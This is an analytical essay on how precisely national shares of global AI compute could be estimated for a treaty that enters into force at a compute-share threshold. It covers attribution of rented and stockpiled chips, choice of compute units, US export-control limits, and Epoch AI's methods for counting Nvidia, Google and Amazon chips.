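# Estimating national shares of global AI compute precisely enough to trigger a treaty

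## What a treaty trigger based on compute shares needs to know

States that sign a multilateral treaty usually have few obligations under it until it enters into force. The treaty sets the condition for this, most often ratification by a certain number of states. A compute-share trigger is a condition of this kind for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), based on the members' share of computing power. For example, the treaty could take effect once the states that have joined hold 80% of the world's AI compute, meaning the combined capacity of the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Until then, a state that has joined may go on building and training as before. The Paris Agreement on climate change used a similar condition, which required both a minimum number of states and a minimum share of greenhouse gas emissions.

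There is no complete register of the world's AI chips, so each state's share has to be estimated, and rival governments have to accept the estimates. How accurate the estimates need to be depends partly on arithmetic and partly on who holds the chips now.

### Why a state might accept the condition

A government that halts AI development on its own gives up its lead and may get little in return. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that a unilateral American pause would cause a delay of around six months, after which the nearest Chinese company would have caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt, so they have no obvious motive to understate what a pause achieves. They think a pact between the United States and China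 that nobody enforced elsewhere would last until the next developer caught up, likely in a couple of years. *The Scramble*, an essay on how governments might handle a sudden crisis over AI, guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the United States had stopped, because Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from.

Suppose a government prefers a joint slowdown to a continued race, and a continued race to slowing down alone. Halting unilaterally risks the worst of these outcomes. Signing a treaty that takes effect only once its signatories hold a high enough share of compute has almost no downside, because either the important rivals join and the slowdown is joint, or they stay out and the race continues as it would have anyway. The condition makes no difference to a government that does not want a slowdown on any terms.

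Some of the people closest to the decision seem to rank the outcomes this way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants AI development to slow. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), made coordination with those states the third step of the plan. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The campaign group PauseAI argues that nobody can expect a country to risk its competitive advantage unless others do the same.

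The same premise can also weaken the case for a treaty. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), an analysis of US technology controls, describes the view that the United States can slow down only if China does too, and notes that this supports the strictest possible export controls. A government that believes it can slow its rival by withholding chips has less need for a treaty. All of these sources are Western, so they cannot establish whether Beijing ranks the outcomes in the same order.

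MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could deter and detect dangerous projects elsewhere without every state joining. If that is right, a treaty can safely start at a threshold such as 80%, before every small holder of compute has joined. But the argument depends on control of supply, and a share of existing chips is only a proxy for that. A group could hold 80% of the world's AI compute and still lack Taiwan, whose factories make most of the chips that non-members would want to buy.

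*The Scramble* notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, and expects a decision on superintelligence to look more like the thirteen days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In that case, governments would have to work with "spies, satellites, inspectors, export data". If they had to assess a trigger that quickly, they would have roughly the estimates that exist today.

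### What the published proposals use instead

We found no trigger based on compute shares in the AI treaty drafts and proposals we examined, though one may exist elsewhere. Several come close, but they use compute or a condition for another purpose.

The draft by Scher and colleagues sets thresholds for individual training runs, counted in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It bans runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft describes it as a bilateral agreement between the United States and China that other nations join later. Deciding who must ratify before the treaty takes effect is hardly a problem with two parties, since both must. The draft's last seven articles set no condition for entry into force, but they give detailed terms for withdrawal. A state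 must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. The closest precedent, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), is the START nuclear treaty of 1991, which was also bilateral and had careful exit terms, including six months' notice.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, the proposal whose name sounds most like a match, has a condition based on risk rather than membership. The parties would pause once AI safety institutes determined that the risks had become unacceptable, according to Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield et al., 2025) developed the proposal from an earlier magazine article.

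The Council of Europe's convention on AI enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). Under a rule like that, Iceland's ratification counts as much as that of the United States. That may be adequate for a convention on human rights, but five small states with no large data centres could bring a compute treaty into force.

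AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of its contributors, reports a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. That estimate is about cheating after a deal is in force. None of these proposals has required an estimate of a state's share before a deal begins.

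### Chips, data centres and two units

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of what running a neural network involves. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from Epoch AI, concentrates on five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Together they account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading designs, while Huawei now relies mainly on SMIC in China. Other firms supply the memory, and server companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo assemble the machines, so a chip may cross several borders before anyone uses it.

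Most AI chips are installed in data centres, which house servers and the power and cooling equipment they need. Scher and colleagues put the power draw of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, at 700 watts, similar to that of an average American home. Epoch AI estimates that a whole facility draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. A site with 100,000 H100s would therefore need about 140 megawatts.

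Chips differ too much in speed to compare by count alone, so estimators convert them to a common unit. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is based on peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, in which each number takes up eight binary digits. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

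US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,980 × 8). The TPP is the same at 16 bits because the chip runs half as fast at twice the bit length. The TPUv7 has a TPP of about 36,000, 2.3 times the H100's.

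For most chips, dividing the TPP by 15,800 gives the H100e. The two measures differ when a chip runs no faster with shorter numbers. A hypothetical chip that performs 500 trillion operations per second at both 16 and 8 bits would have a TPP of 8,000, about half that of an H100, but would count as only a quarter of an H100e. Switching from TPP to H100e would nearly halve the share of a country with many such chips. Both measures are also based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that performance in use can differ.

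### The trigger as a formula

Write *C<sub>i</sub>* for the AI compute of country *i*, in H100e, and *T* for the threshold. The treaty enters into force when

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{members}} C_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{world}} C_j} \geq T$$

The numerator is the members' total compute, and the denominator is the world total. Calculating each *C<sub>i</sub>* requires counting the chips of every type, converting them to H100e, and assigning each chip to a country. Mistakes at some of these steps affect the share more than mistakes at others.

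Suppose an estimator credits members with 80 units and non-members with 20, so that *S* comes out at exactly 80%. The true share then depends on the mistake:

| What the estimator got wrong | True calculation | True share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed 5 units that members hold | 85 / 105 | 81.0% |
| Missed 5 units that non-members hold | 80 / 105 | 76.2% |
| Credited members with 5 units that non-members hold | 75 / 100 | 75.0% |
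| Undercounted every country in the same proportion | 88 / 110 | 80.0% |

The members' share, *S*, is their compute divided by the world total. Failing to count chips in member states lowers both numbers, so most of the error cancels. Failing to count chips in non-member states lowers only the total. Assigning members' chips to non-members, or the reverse, changes the numerator but not the total, so misassigning 5% of the world's compute in one direction shifts the share by five percentage points. For small counting errors, the share changes by roughly *S*(1 − *S*) times the difference between members' and non-members' percentage errors. At a share of 80%, that multiplier is 0.16, so a 10% error in the members' count alone shifts the share by only about 1.6 percentage points.

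This cancelling happens only if the numerator and denominator come from the same count. Members might instead declare their own chips while an outside body estimates the world total from sales. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales run from about two-thirds of the central figure to 1.5 times it. If a world total of 100 units were that uncertain, members declaring 80 units might hold as little as 53% of the world's compute. The low end of the range for the world total would give them an impossible share of more than 100%.

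### A few large holders

AI compute is distributed very unevenly among countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, based on customs records and Chinese production. If those figures are right, all other countries combined have about 18%. The Carnegie Endowment found that almost three-quarters of advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. Ownership is just as concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding an estimated 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

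With these holdings, the United States has 72% of the compute and all other countries combined have 28%. Any threshold between those two figures is therefore met if the United States joins and missed if it doesn't, so fairly crude estimates are enough. At *T* = 50%, the estimate of the American share could be off by twenty points without changing the result.

An 80% threshold is much harder to judge, because the United States and China together hold 82%. Wrongly attributing two points of the world's compute to them would be enough to reverse the finding, as would undercounting everyone else's chips by about an eighth. An 80% threshold also doesn't guarantee that China joins. The United States could reach it with partners holding 8 of the remaining 18 points, which would defeat the purpose for an American government that signed in order to bind China. Only a threshold above 90% or a clause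 requiring China's membership would prevent this.

The jumps will also change size. Rhodium Group projects that American compute in 2030 could be 3 to 17 times what Chinese firms can use, depending on US policy and how quickly China's chip production grows. If the two countries still held 82% of the world total between them, China's share of that total would be about 20% if the ratio were 3 and under 5% if it were 17. All other countries together would then hold just under 80% or about 95%, so the 80% clause could be met without China only in the second case. This calculation is approximate because Rhodium Group compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, which counts a chip in an American data centre on both sides if a Chinese company rents it.

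## Deciding what counts as a country's compute

When a Chinese company rents chips in an American data centre, a treaty could credit them to the United States or to China. Negotiators have to settle this before anyone starts counting. They also have to decide whether a chip counts while it sits in a warehouse, what unit to measure compute in, and which chips are too weak or too old to include. Some of these choices change a country's share by more than a counting error would.

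### Where a rented chip belongs

The location basis assigns a chip to the country where it is located. The ownership basis assigns it to the country where its owner is headquartered, and the use basis to the country where the company using it is headquartered. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia holds 20,000 H100s, which a Singaporean firm owns and rents to a Chinese AI developer. The chips count towards Malaysia's compute by location, Singapore's by ownership and China's by use.

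Megaspeed is a real case much like this one. Rhodium Group describes it as a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, a newsletter summary of press reports, calls it Malaysian and lists Alibaba and ByteDance among the Chinese companies using such services. The two accounts appeared within a week of each other, and their disagreement suggests that any rule based on a company's headquarters could be hard to apply.

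Location is the easiest basis to enforce. If China joins the treaty but Malaysia and Singapore stay out, the use basis counts the 20,000 chips towards the threshold even though no member can send inspectors to the building or cut off its electricity. Beijing could order the developer to stop, but the owner could then rent the chips to a developer from another country outside the treaty. Location also changes more slowly than use, because a rental contract can end at short notice, while moving 20,000 chips requires export papers and another building with enough power.

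The argument for counting compute by owner is that an owner can refuse to renew a lease or switch the machines off, and its home government can order it to do so. But it can be hard to decide who the owner is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation that would have limited exports of AI chips country by country. It notes that one company may own a data centre and another the chips inside it, while others provide security or use the computing power. The bureau chose the owner of the chips as the main applicant for authorisation and required the operator to have authorisation too. Company registration can also mislead. Crawford cites a CBS News report that two California companies buying Nvidia's most advanced chips were Chinese-owned. US rules deal with this by looking at where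 the ultimate parent company is headquartered.

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found similar gaps across the wider AI supply chain between where companies are headquartered and where they operate. Swiss companies supply nine of the chain's 137 elements, but only one involves production or operations in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, while Vietnam hosts four. They warn that a company having its headquarters or operations in a country doesn't by itself show that the government has control.

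Governments worry about who can train and run powerful models, and the use basis comes closest to measuring that. But it is hard to decide who the user is. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) points out that at least 16 providers headquartered outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model. If Amazon runs a Chinese model for a Brazilian customer, the chips are American on the use basis as defined here, but a government could argue for any of the three countries.

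The United States has nevertheless started to regulate use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 2026, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American. New chips for the example data centre would therefore need a licence because of both its location and who rents it. The United States can regulate use because it controls the supply of chips and can cut off an owner that breaks the rules, which a treaty secretariat would have no power to do.

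Location is therefore the better basis for the trigger. The treaty could cover rentals separately by barring members' companies from running workloads abroad that they may not run at home.

### Estimates by user

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five American developers used at the end of 2025. The figures cover research, training and inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Epoch AI based them on the developers' disclosures of power capacity where it could, and otherwise on financial filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of large data centres.

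| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. The ranking of companies therefore depends heavily on whether compute is counted by ownership or by use, but either way the compute counts as American, because both the cloud providers and the developers are American.

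Much of the uncertainty in these figures would also matter less for a national share. The interval for Google DeepMind is from 36% below the median to 61% above it, because Epoch AI does not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other products. Estimating a national share would only require knowing how much compute Google rents to foreign customers. But the explorer includes no Chinese developers, so it can't show how much compute Chinese companies use.

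Rhodium Group's comparison of American and Chinese compute estimates how much US policy could change the Chinese figure. If the US government strictly enforced its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdrew licences for H200 exports, the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of 6 times. Assuming the American total stays the same, about half of the compute Chinese firms could otherwise use that year would therefore depend on rentals, smuggling and licensed H200s.

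In Rhodium Group's other scenario, the US government steers Chinese rentals through large American cloud companies. The ratio then peaks at 7 to 1 in 2027 and falls to between 5 to 1 and 3 to 1 by 2030. Some of the compute counted as China's by use would then count as America's by ownership, and also by location if the chips were in the United States.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Washington had permitted sales to approved Chinese customers, but Beijing was holding back large-scale imports to avoid relying more on American technology. Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

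The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e. That is roughly what SpaceXAI used for all purposes at the end of 2025. Running the chips would take about 840 megawatts. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that most of the licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them.

On the use basis, these chips count toward no country's total. On the ownership basis, the answer depends on whether the Chinese buyers have taken legal title, and Reuters did not report whether they have. On the location basis, the chips are China's if the treaty treats Hong Kong as part of China. US export rules do, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

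Suppose the world total is 40 million H100e, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic. Suppose also that the United States and China are the only members and hold 82% of it, with the stockpile included in China's part. Leaving the stockpile out of the count would lower the members' share only to 81.7%, because the world total would shrink too. If the treaty did not extend to Hong Kong and the chips counted as a non-member's, the share would fall to 80.5%. With an 80% threshold, that would remove three-quarters of the members' two-point margin.

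Licence records would give a very different number. Crawford cites a House committee's finding that the US government approved sales of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. AsiaOne repeats a July report by *The Information* that Beijing's approvals could total fewer than 200,000 H200s. An estimator could credit China with 879,000 chips, 600,000 or far fewer, depending on whether they count American licences, deliveries to Hong Kong or chips in use.

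The Diffusion Rule had the same problem. It limited each country's "installed base", but the bureau planned to track this by adding up the chips in approved licences. Chips that private companies stored in warehouses under a special licence exception did not count towards a country's limit, but exporters had to record what entered and left each warehouse and update those records at least every six months.

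A treaty should probably count stored chips and list them separately from installed ones. Otherwise, a government could lower its share by leaving chips in their boxes until after the count, and an owner with spare power can install them fairly quickly. The case for excluding stored chips is strongest where there is no power to run them, as in Hong Kong.

Chips in transit raise a similar problem because the world's stock is growing fast. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, chips that arrived in the past month make up 7 to 8% of the total. A delay that affects every country equally leaves the shares unchanged. But suppose members with 80% of the world's chips took three months to install new ones, while non-members installed theirs at once. A count of installed chips would put the members' share at about 76%. Counting chips from the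 day they enter a country would avoid most of this error.

### Choosing the unit

H100e and TPP both measure a chip's peak arithmetic speed. That speed does not depend on software, estimators can look it up for most chips, and a laboratory can test it. The January 2026 rule on H200 exports (Federal Register, 2026) already requires an independent American laboratory to check each shipment's TPP and memory bandwidth, though it may test a sample.

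But peak speed is a poor guide to how fast a chip can run a model. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, and it often finishes the arithmetic before the next parameters arrive. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, then limits the speed. When many chips run one model together, the links between them can also limit the speed.

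Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, introduced in November 2026, accounts for memory and for communication between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running AI agents that work through tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year. Peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Newer chips evidently improved more in memory and communication than in arithmetic.

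This matters for national shares because countries do not all buy the same chips. A country could have started that year with 10% of the world's capacity on both measures and increased its 8-bit compute 2.6-fold like everyone else, but with chips no better at inference than its old ones. It would still have 10% of the world's peak compute, but only 5.7% of the world's agentic inference capacity (10% × 2.6 / 4.6). Export controls that keep a country from buying the newest chips could put it in roughly this position.

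China's share of compute could depend on whether chips are measured by arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with reduced arithmetic speed to comply with US rules but fast memory. Nvidia rates it at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 15% of the H100's speed, but its memory bandwidth is 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Suppose one country has 90,000 H100s and another has 60,000 H20s. The second has 9% of their combined compute by peak 8-bit speed and 44% by memory bandwidth. An index that combined the two measures would give it a share between those figures.

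Megawatts are an attractive measure because outsiders can often estimate a site's power supply without knowing what is inside. But newer chips do more work per watt, so measuring in megawatts would overstate the shares of countries with older or less efficient chips. OpenAI reported that its capacity grew 9.5-fold, from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute in H100e rose about 17-fold.

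For a treaty, peak speed is probably the least bad choice. An inference index depends on which models and tasks its designers choose, and rivals would argue over that choice each time AI systems changed. The treaty could instead include a fixed table of each chip's value in H100e, with a procedure for adding new chips. Estimators could then repeat the calculation at 16 bits and with an inference index. If all three calculations put the members above the threshold, the choice of unit would not affect the finding.

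### Weak chips and dead chips

The Diffusion Rule counted chips in category 3A090.a of the export rules. In January 2025 that category began at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, about 30% of an H100's, with a lower limit for chips with more performance per unit of area. A cut-off like this keeps laptops and most gaming hardware out of the count, but it also encourages companies to design chips just below it.

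That cut-off could exclude a lot of compute. AsiaOne carried an October 2026 Reuters report that three large Chinese technology companies, including ByteDance, had ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with US export rules. If each card had a TPP just under 4,800, the count would miss the whole order, which would be about 900,000 H100e, or 1.5 times the Hong Kong stockpile. A lower cut-off for chips installed in data centres would include bulk orders like this one without requiring a count of home computers.

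Under the Diffusion Rule, a chip stopped counting towards a limit after "loss, damage, failure, relocation, and resale". This makes sense when each limit covers one company or country, but in a worldwide count, a chip that moves between countries has to be added to the second country's total when it is removed from the first's. Loss is the riskiest reason for removing a chip, because a smuggled chip can look like a lost one in its owner's records. A treaty could require proof that a chip was destroyed, or an entry for it in another country's count, before a country removes it from its own.

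Old chips have little effect on national shares of compute. If the world's stock has grown 2.6-fold every year, chips more than three years old make up at most 6% of it (1 / 2.6³). If members with an 80% share removed all of theirs and non-members removed none, the members' share would fall by about one percentage point. The effect would be larger if growth slowed, or if one side kept its old chips because it could not buy new ones.

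### Compute quantities already in US law

American regulators have already had to make many of these choices. The table converts the main limits into H100s, counting each H100 as 15,800 TPP.

| Rule | Limit in TPP | In H100s | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 790 million | 50,000 | Total for one country through 2027, excluding specially authorised companies |
| January 2025 | 633 million, rising to 5,064 million in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | One authorised company's chips in one country |
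| January 2025 | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 | Orders by one buyer that need no licence |
| January 2026 | 21,000 | 1.3 | A single chip eligible for case-by-case review for export to China |
| November 2026 | 12 million | 760 | Compute that a data centre provides to companies based in China and certain other countries |

The limit of 790 million TPP applied to most countries outside a group of 19 that included the United States and its close allies. China and other arms-embargoed countries faced a presumption of denial instead. The limit covered only some of the chips in a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company called ABC, whose chips count against the host country's limit until it becomes an authorised company and gets its own allowance.

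The Diffusion Rule also set percentage limits, which come closest to the compute share a treaty would use. Companies based in the 19 countries could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad, on condition that they placed no more than 25% of their AI compute outside the 19, and no more than 7% in any one country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States. An American company with a million H100e could therefore have put up to 500,000 abroad, including at most 250,000 outside the 19 countries and at most 70,000 in any one country outside them. The rule counted each company's total compute by ownership and the part abroad by location.

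These provisions are useful as drafting models, but they give no evidence about how well the measurements would have worked, because the government never enforced the Diffusion Rule. It announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026.

The January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of exports to China of the H200 and similar chips, subject to conditions that include a volume limit. The total TPP of a product exported to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). Both totals run from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the licence application. Because the limit compares shipments of a single product, at most one chip can go to China for every two that go to the United States.

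The exporter can calculate that ratio from its own sales records, just as a company could have checked the Diffusion Rule's percentages against its own inventory. Neither calculation requires an estimate of the world total. A treaty trigger requires both that estimate and figures from companies and governments that may not want to provide them.

The November 2026 rule regulates use, and its threshold is far lower than most earlier ones. Morrison Foerster puts it at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. A site with that many would draw about one megawatt. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, networked to share work and data as a single system. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites without passing the threshold. A treaty that assigned chips by use would have to add those ten contracts together, which would require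 knowing the customers of every data centre involved.

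## Counting the AI chips made and sold

Every country's compute share has the same denominator, the world's total AI compute. The companies that design AI chips know how many they have sold, but most publish only their revenue. For its AI Chip Sales database, Epoch AI estimates the number of chips from that revenue, supplemented by analysts' estimates, press reports and occasional remarks by executives. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

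### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the compute in Epoch AI's database, so an error in the count of its chips matters more than an error in any other company's. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that count by dividing Nvidia's revenue from each chip model by the model's average price.

The revenue comes from Nvidia's quarterly results. Nvidia reports data-centre sales separately from sales of gaming and car chips, and divides the data-centre sales into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly AI chips. Compute revenue rose from about $11 billion in the financial year to January 2023 to $102 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services.

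The next step is to split the revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish this breakdown, but its executives give many details when they present quarterly results. For example, Nvidia reported $11 billion of revenue in the quarter to January 2025 from Blackwell, the generation of chips after Hopper, which includes the H100. The next quarter, it said Blackwell made up nearly 70% of data-centre compute revenue. Epoch AI infers sales of the special models for China from China's share of revenue. It counts sales of some minor products as zero, including the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip.

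Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia has no public price list for these chips and large customers negotiate. Most Blackwell chips are sold in racks of 72. Analysts estimate that a rack of B200s, the first main Blackwell model, sells for $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per chip. But some of that money counts as networking revenue, and some goes to the companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, which it calls "a somewhat unprincipled widening" of a narrower range. It uses $38,000 to $49,000 for the later B300, which has about 100 gigabytes more memory.

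For example, Converge Digest reports that Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion in the financial quarter from late July to late October 2025. Compute made up about 84% of data-centre revenue over the first three quarters of that financial year. Applying that share to the quarter gives $43 billion of compute revenue, or about $42 billion without software and cloud services. Epoch AI's published counts for October imply that about 5% of the $42 billion came from Hopper chips, 30% from the B200 and 65% from the B300.

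| Chip | Revenue | Price range | Central price | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (Hopper) | $2.1 billion | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 | 82,000 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $12.6 billion | $33,000–42,000 | $37,200 | 339,000 | 857,000 |
| B300 | $27.3 billion | $38,000–49,000 | $43,200 | 632,000 | 1,597,000 |
| Total | $42 billion | | | 1,053,000 | 2,536,000 |

Each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents (H100e), so Blackwell accounts for 97% of the quarter's compute. The central price is the geometric mean of the range.

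Epoch AI runs the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from their ranges each time, and takes the middle 90% of the results as its 90% interval. For July to September 2025, it estimates 541,000 B300s, with an interval of 461,000 to 638,000. This interval runs from 15% below the central figure to 18% above it, much narrower than the database's typical factor of 1.5 either way. The price range alone would produce an interval from 12% below to 14% above, so most of the uncertainty about the number of B300s comes from uncertainty about their price.

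### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave outsiders a rare chance to test the model by disclosing how many chips the company had shipped, excluding China. By October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and what a slide called 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Each Blackwell chip contains two dies (separate pieces of silicon), and Nvidia was counting each die as a GPU, so the Blackwell figure means 3 million chips in the usual sense.

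Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells for the same period. That is 7.5% above Nvidia's figure for Hopper and about 15% below its figure for Blackwell. The two errors nearly cancel in the total number of chips (6.84 million against Nvidia's 7 million), but less so in compute, because a Blackwell is much faster than a Hopper. Measured in H100e, the model's total is about 7% below Nvidia's.

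The Hopper result is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price estimates for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. That adjustment accounts for some of the model's agreement with the disclosure. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 per chip, while Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper. Rounding could account for some of that difference, as could sales of the L40 and of server parts, which the model counts as Hopper revenue.

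Rounding can't explain the Blackwell gap, since 2.54 million chips would be about 5 million dies, not 6 million. Epoch AI suggests several other causes, and rough arithmetic shows how much of the gap each could explain.

The model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue. The 300,000 surplus Hoppers, at about $28,000 each, account for $8.4 billion. Moving that revenue to Blackwell would add about 210,000 Blackwells at the model's average price of about $39,000, closing a little under half of the gap.

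The Blackwell prices could also be too high. The same revenue would correspond to 3 million chips if the average price were about $33,000. That is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for the B200 and well below its range for the B300, so price is unlikely to be the whole explanation either, though a combination of the two would be enough.

The last possibility is that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper Blackwell variants, including the less powerful B100, than the model assumes. The model would then be missing chips but not as much compute, and the 7% shortfall in H100e would be smaller.

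Epoch AI decided not to resolve the difference. Its model also had a bug, which is recorded in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The Nvidia code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the count too low. Outsiders could find such a mistake because Epoch AI publishes its code, and a treaty body would be wise to do the same.

### Google, Amazon and AMD

Google uses most of its AI chips, called TPUs, itself, so it has few outside sales to count. But it buys them from Broadcom, which handles the detailed design and orders them from TSMC. Broadcom publishes its combined revenue from AI chips and related networking equipment, which was about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year. Broadcom put custom chips at about 65% of the total in one quarter, which suggests about $13 billion for the whole year. Epoch AI estimates that about $12 billion of that came from Google.

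Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates it from production costs. It adds up the cost of the die, memory, packaging and remaining parts, then divides the total by one minus Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs. Epoch AI thinks the margin is about 60% but could be anywhere from 50% to 65%. A chip that costs Broadcom $5,000 to produce would then sell for between $10,000 and $14,300, and the same spending would buy 43% more chips at the lower price than at the higher one.

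Epoch AI must also guess which TPU models Broadcom was making in each quarter, relying heavily on conversations with experts. The relative uncertainty is greatest when a new model arrives. For July to September 2025, Epoch AI estimates 729,000 of the established TPUv6e (90% interval 563,000 to 921,000) and 51,000 of the new TPUv7 (90% interval 24,000 to 78,000).

This method is getting harder to use as Google's purchases grow. Epoch AI puts TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100e, double the compute of the previous quarter. Broadcom's quarterly revenue from AI chips has reached $16.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. But CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom now also ships a chip for OpenAI, and an outsider can't easily separate the two customers. If Epoch AI attributed $1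 billion of OpenAI's spending to Google, it would count about 83,000 TPUv7s that don't exist, or some 190,000 H100e. The error in the world total would be smaller, because the count would also omit OpenAI's real chips. It would hardly change any country's share when compute is counted by owner, since both companies are American.

The clearest example of error in these methods is an estimate of Amazon's chips. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, its main AI chip at the time. Epoch AI was "relatively confident", according to the database, that the number was above 2 million. A month later, Amazon announced that it had "1.4 million chips landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's figure and suggests an error of about 10%, because "landed" could mean delivered or working and the announcement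 came five weeks after the end of the year.

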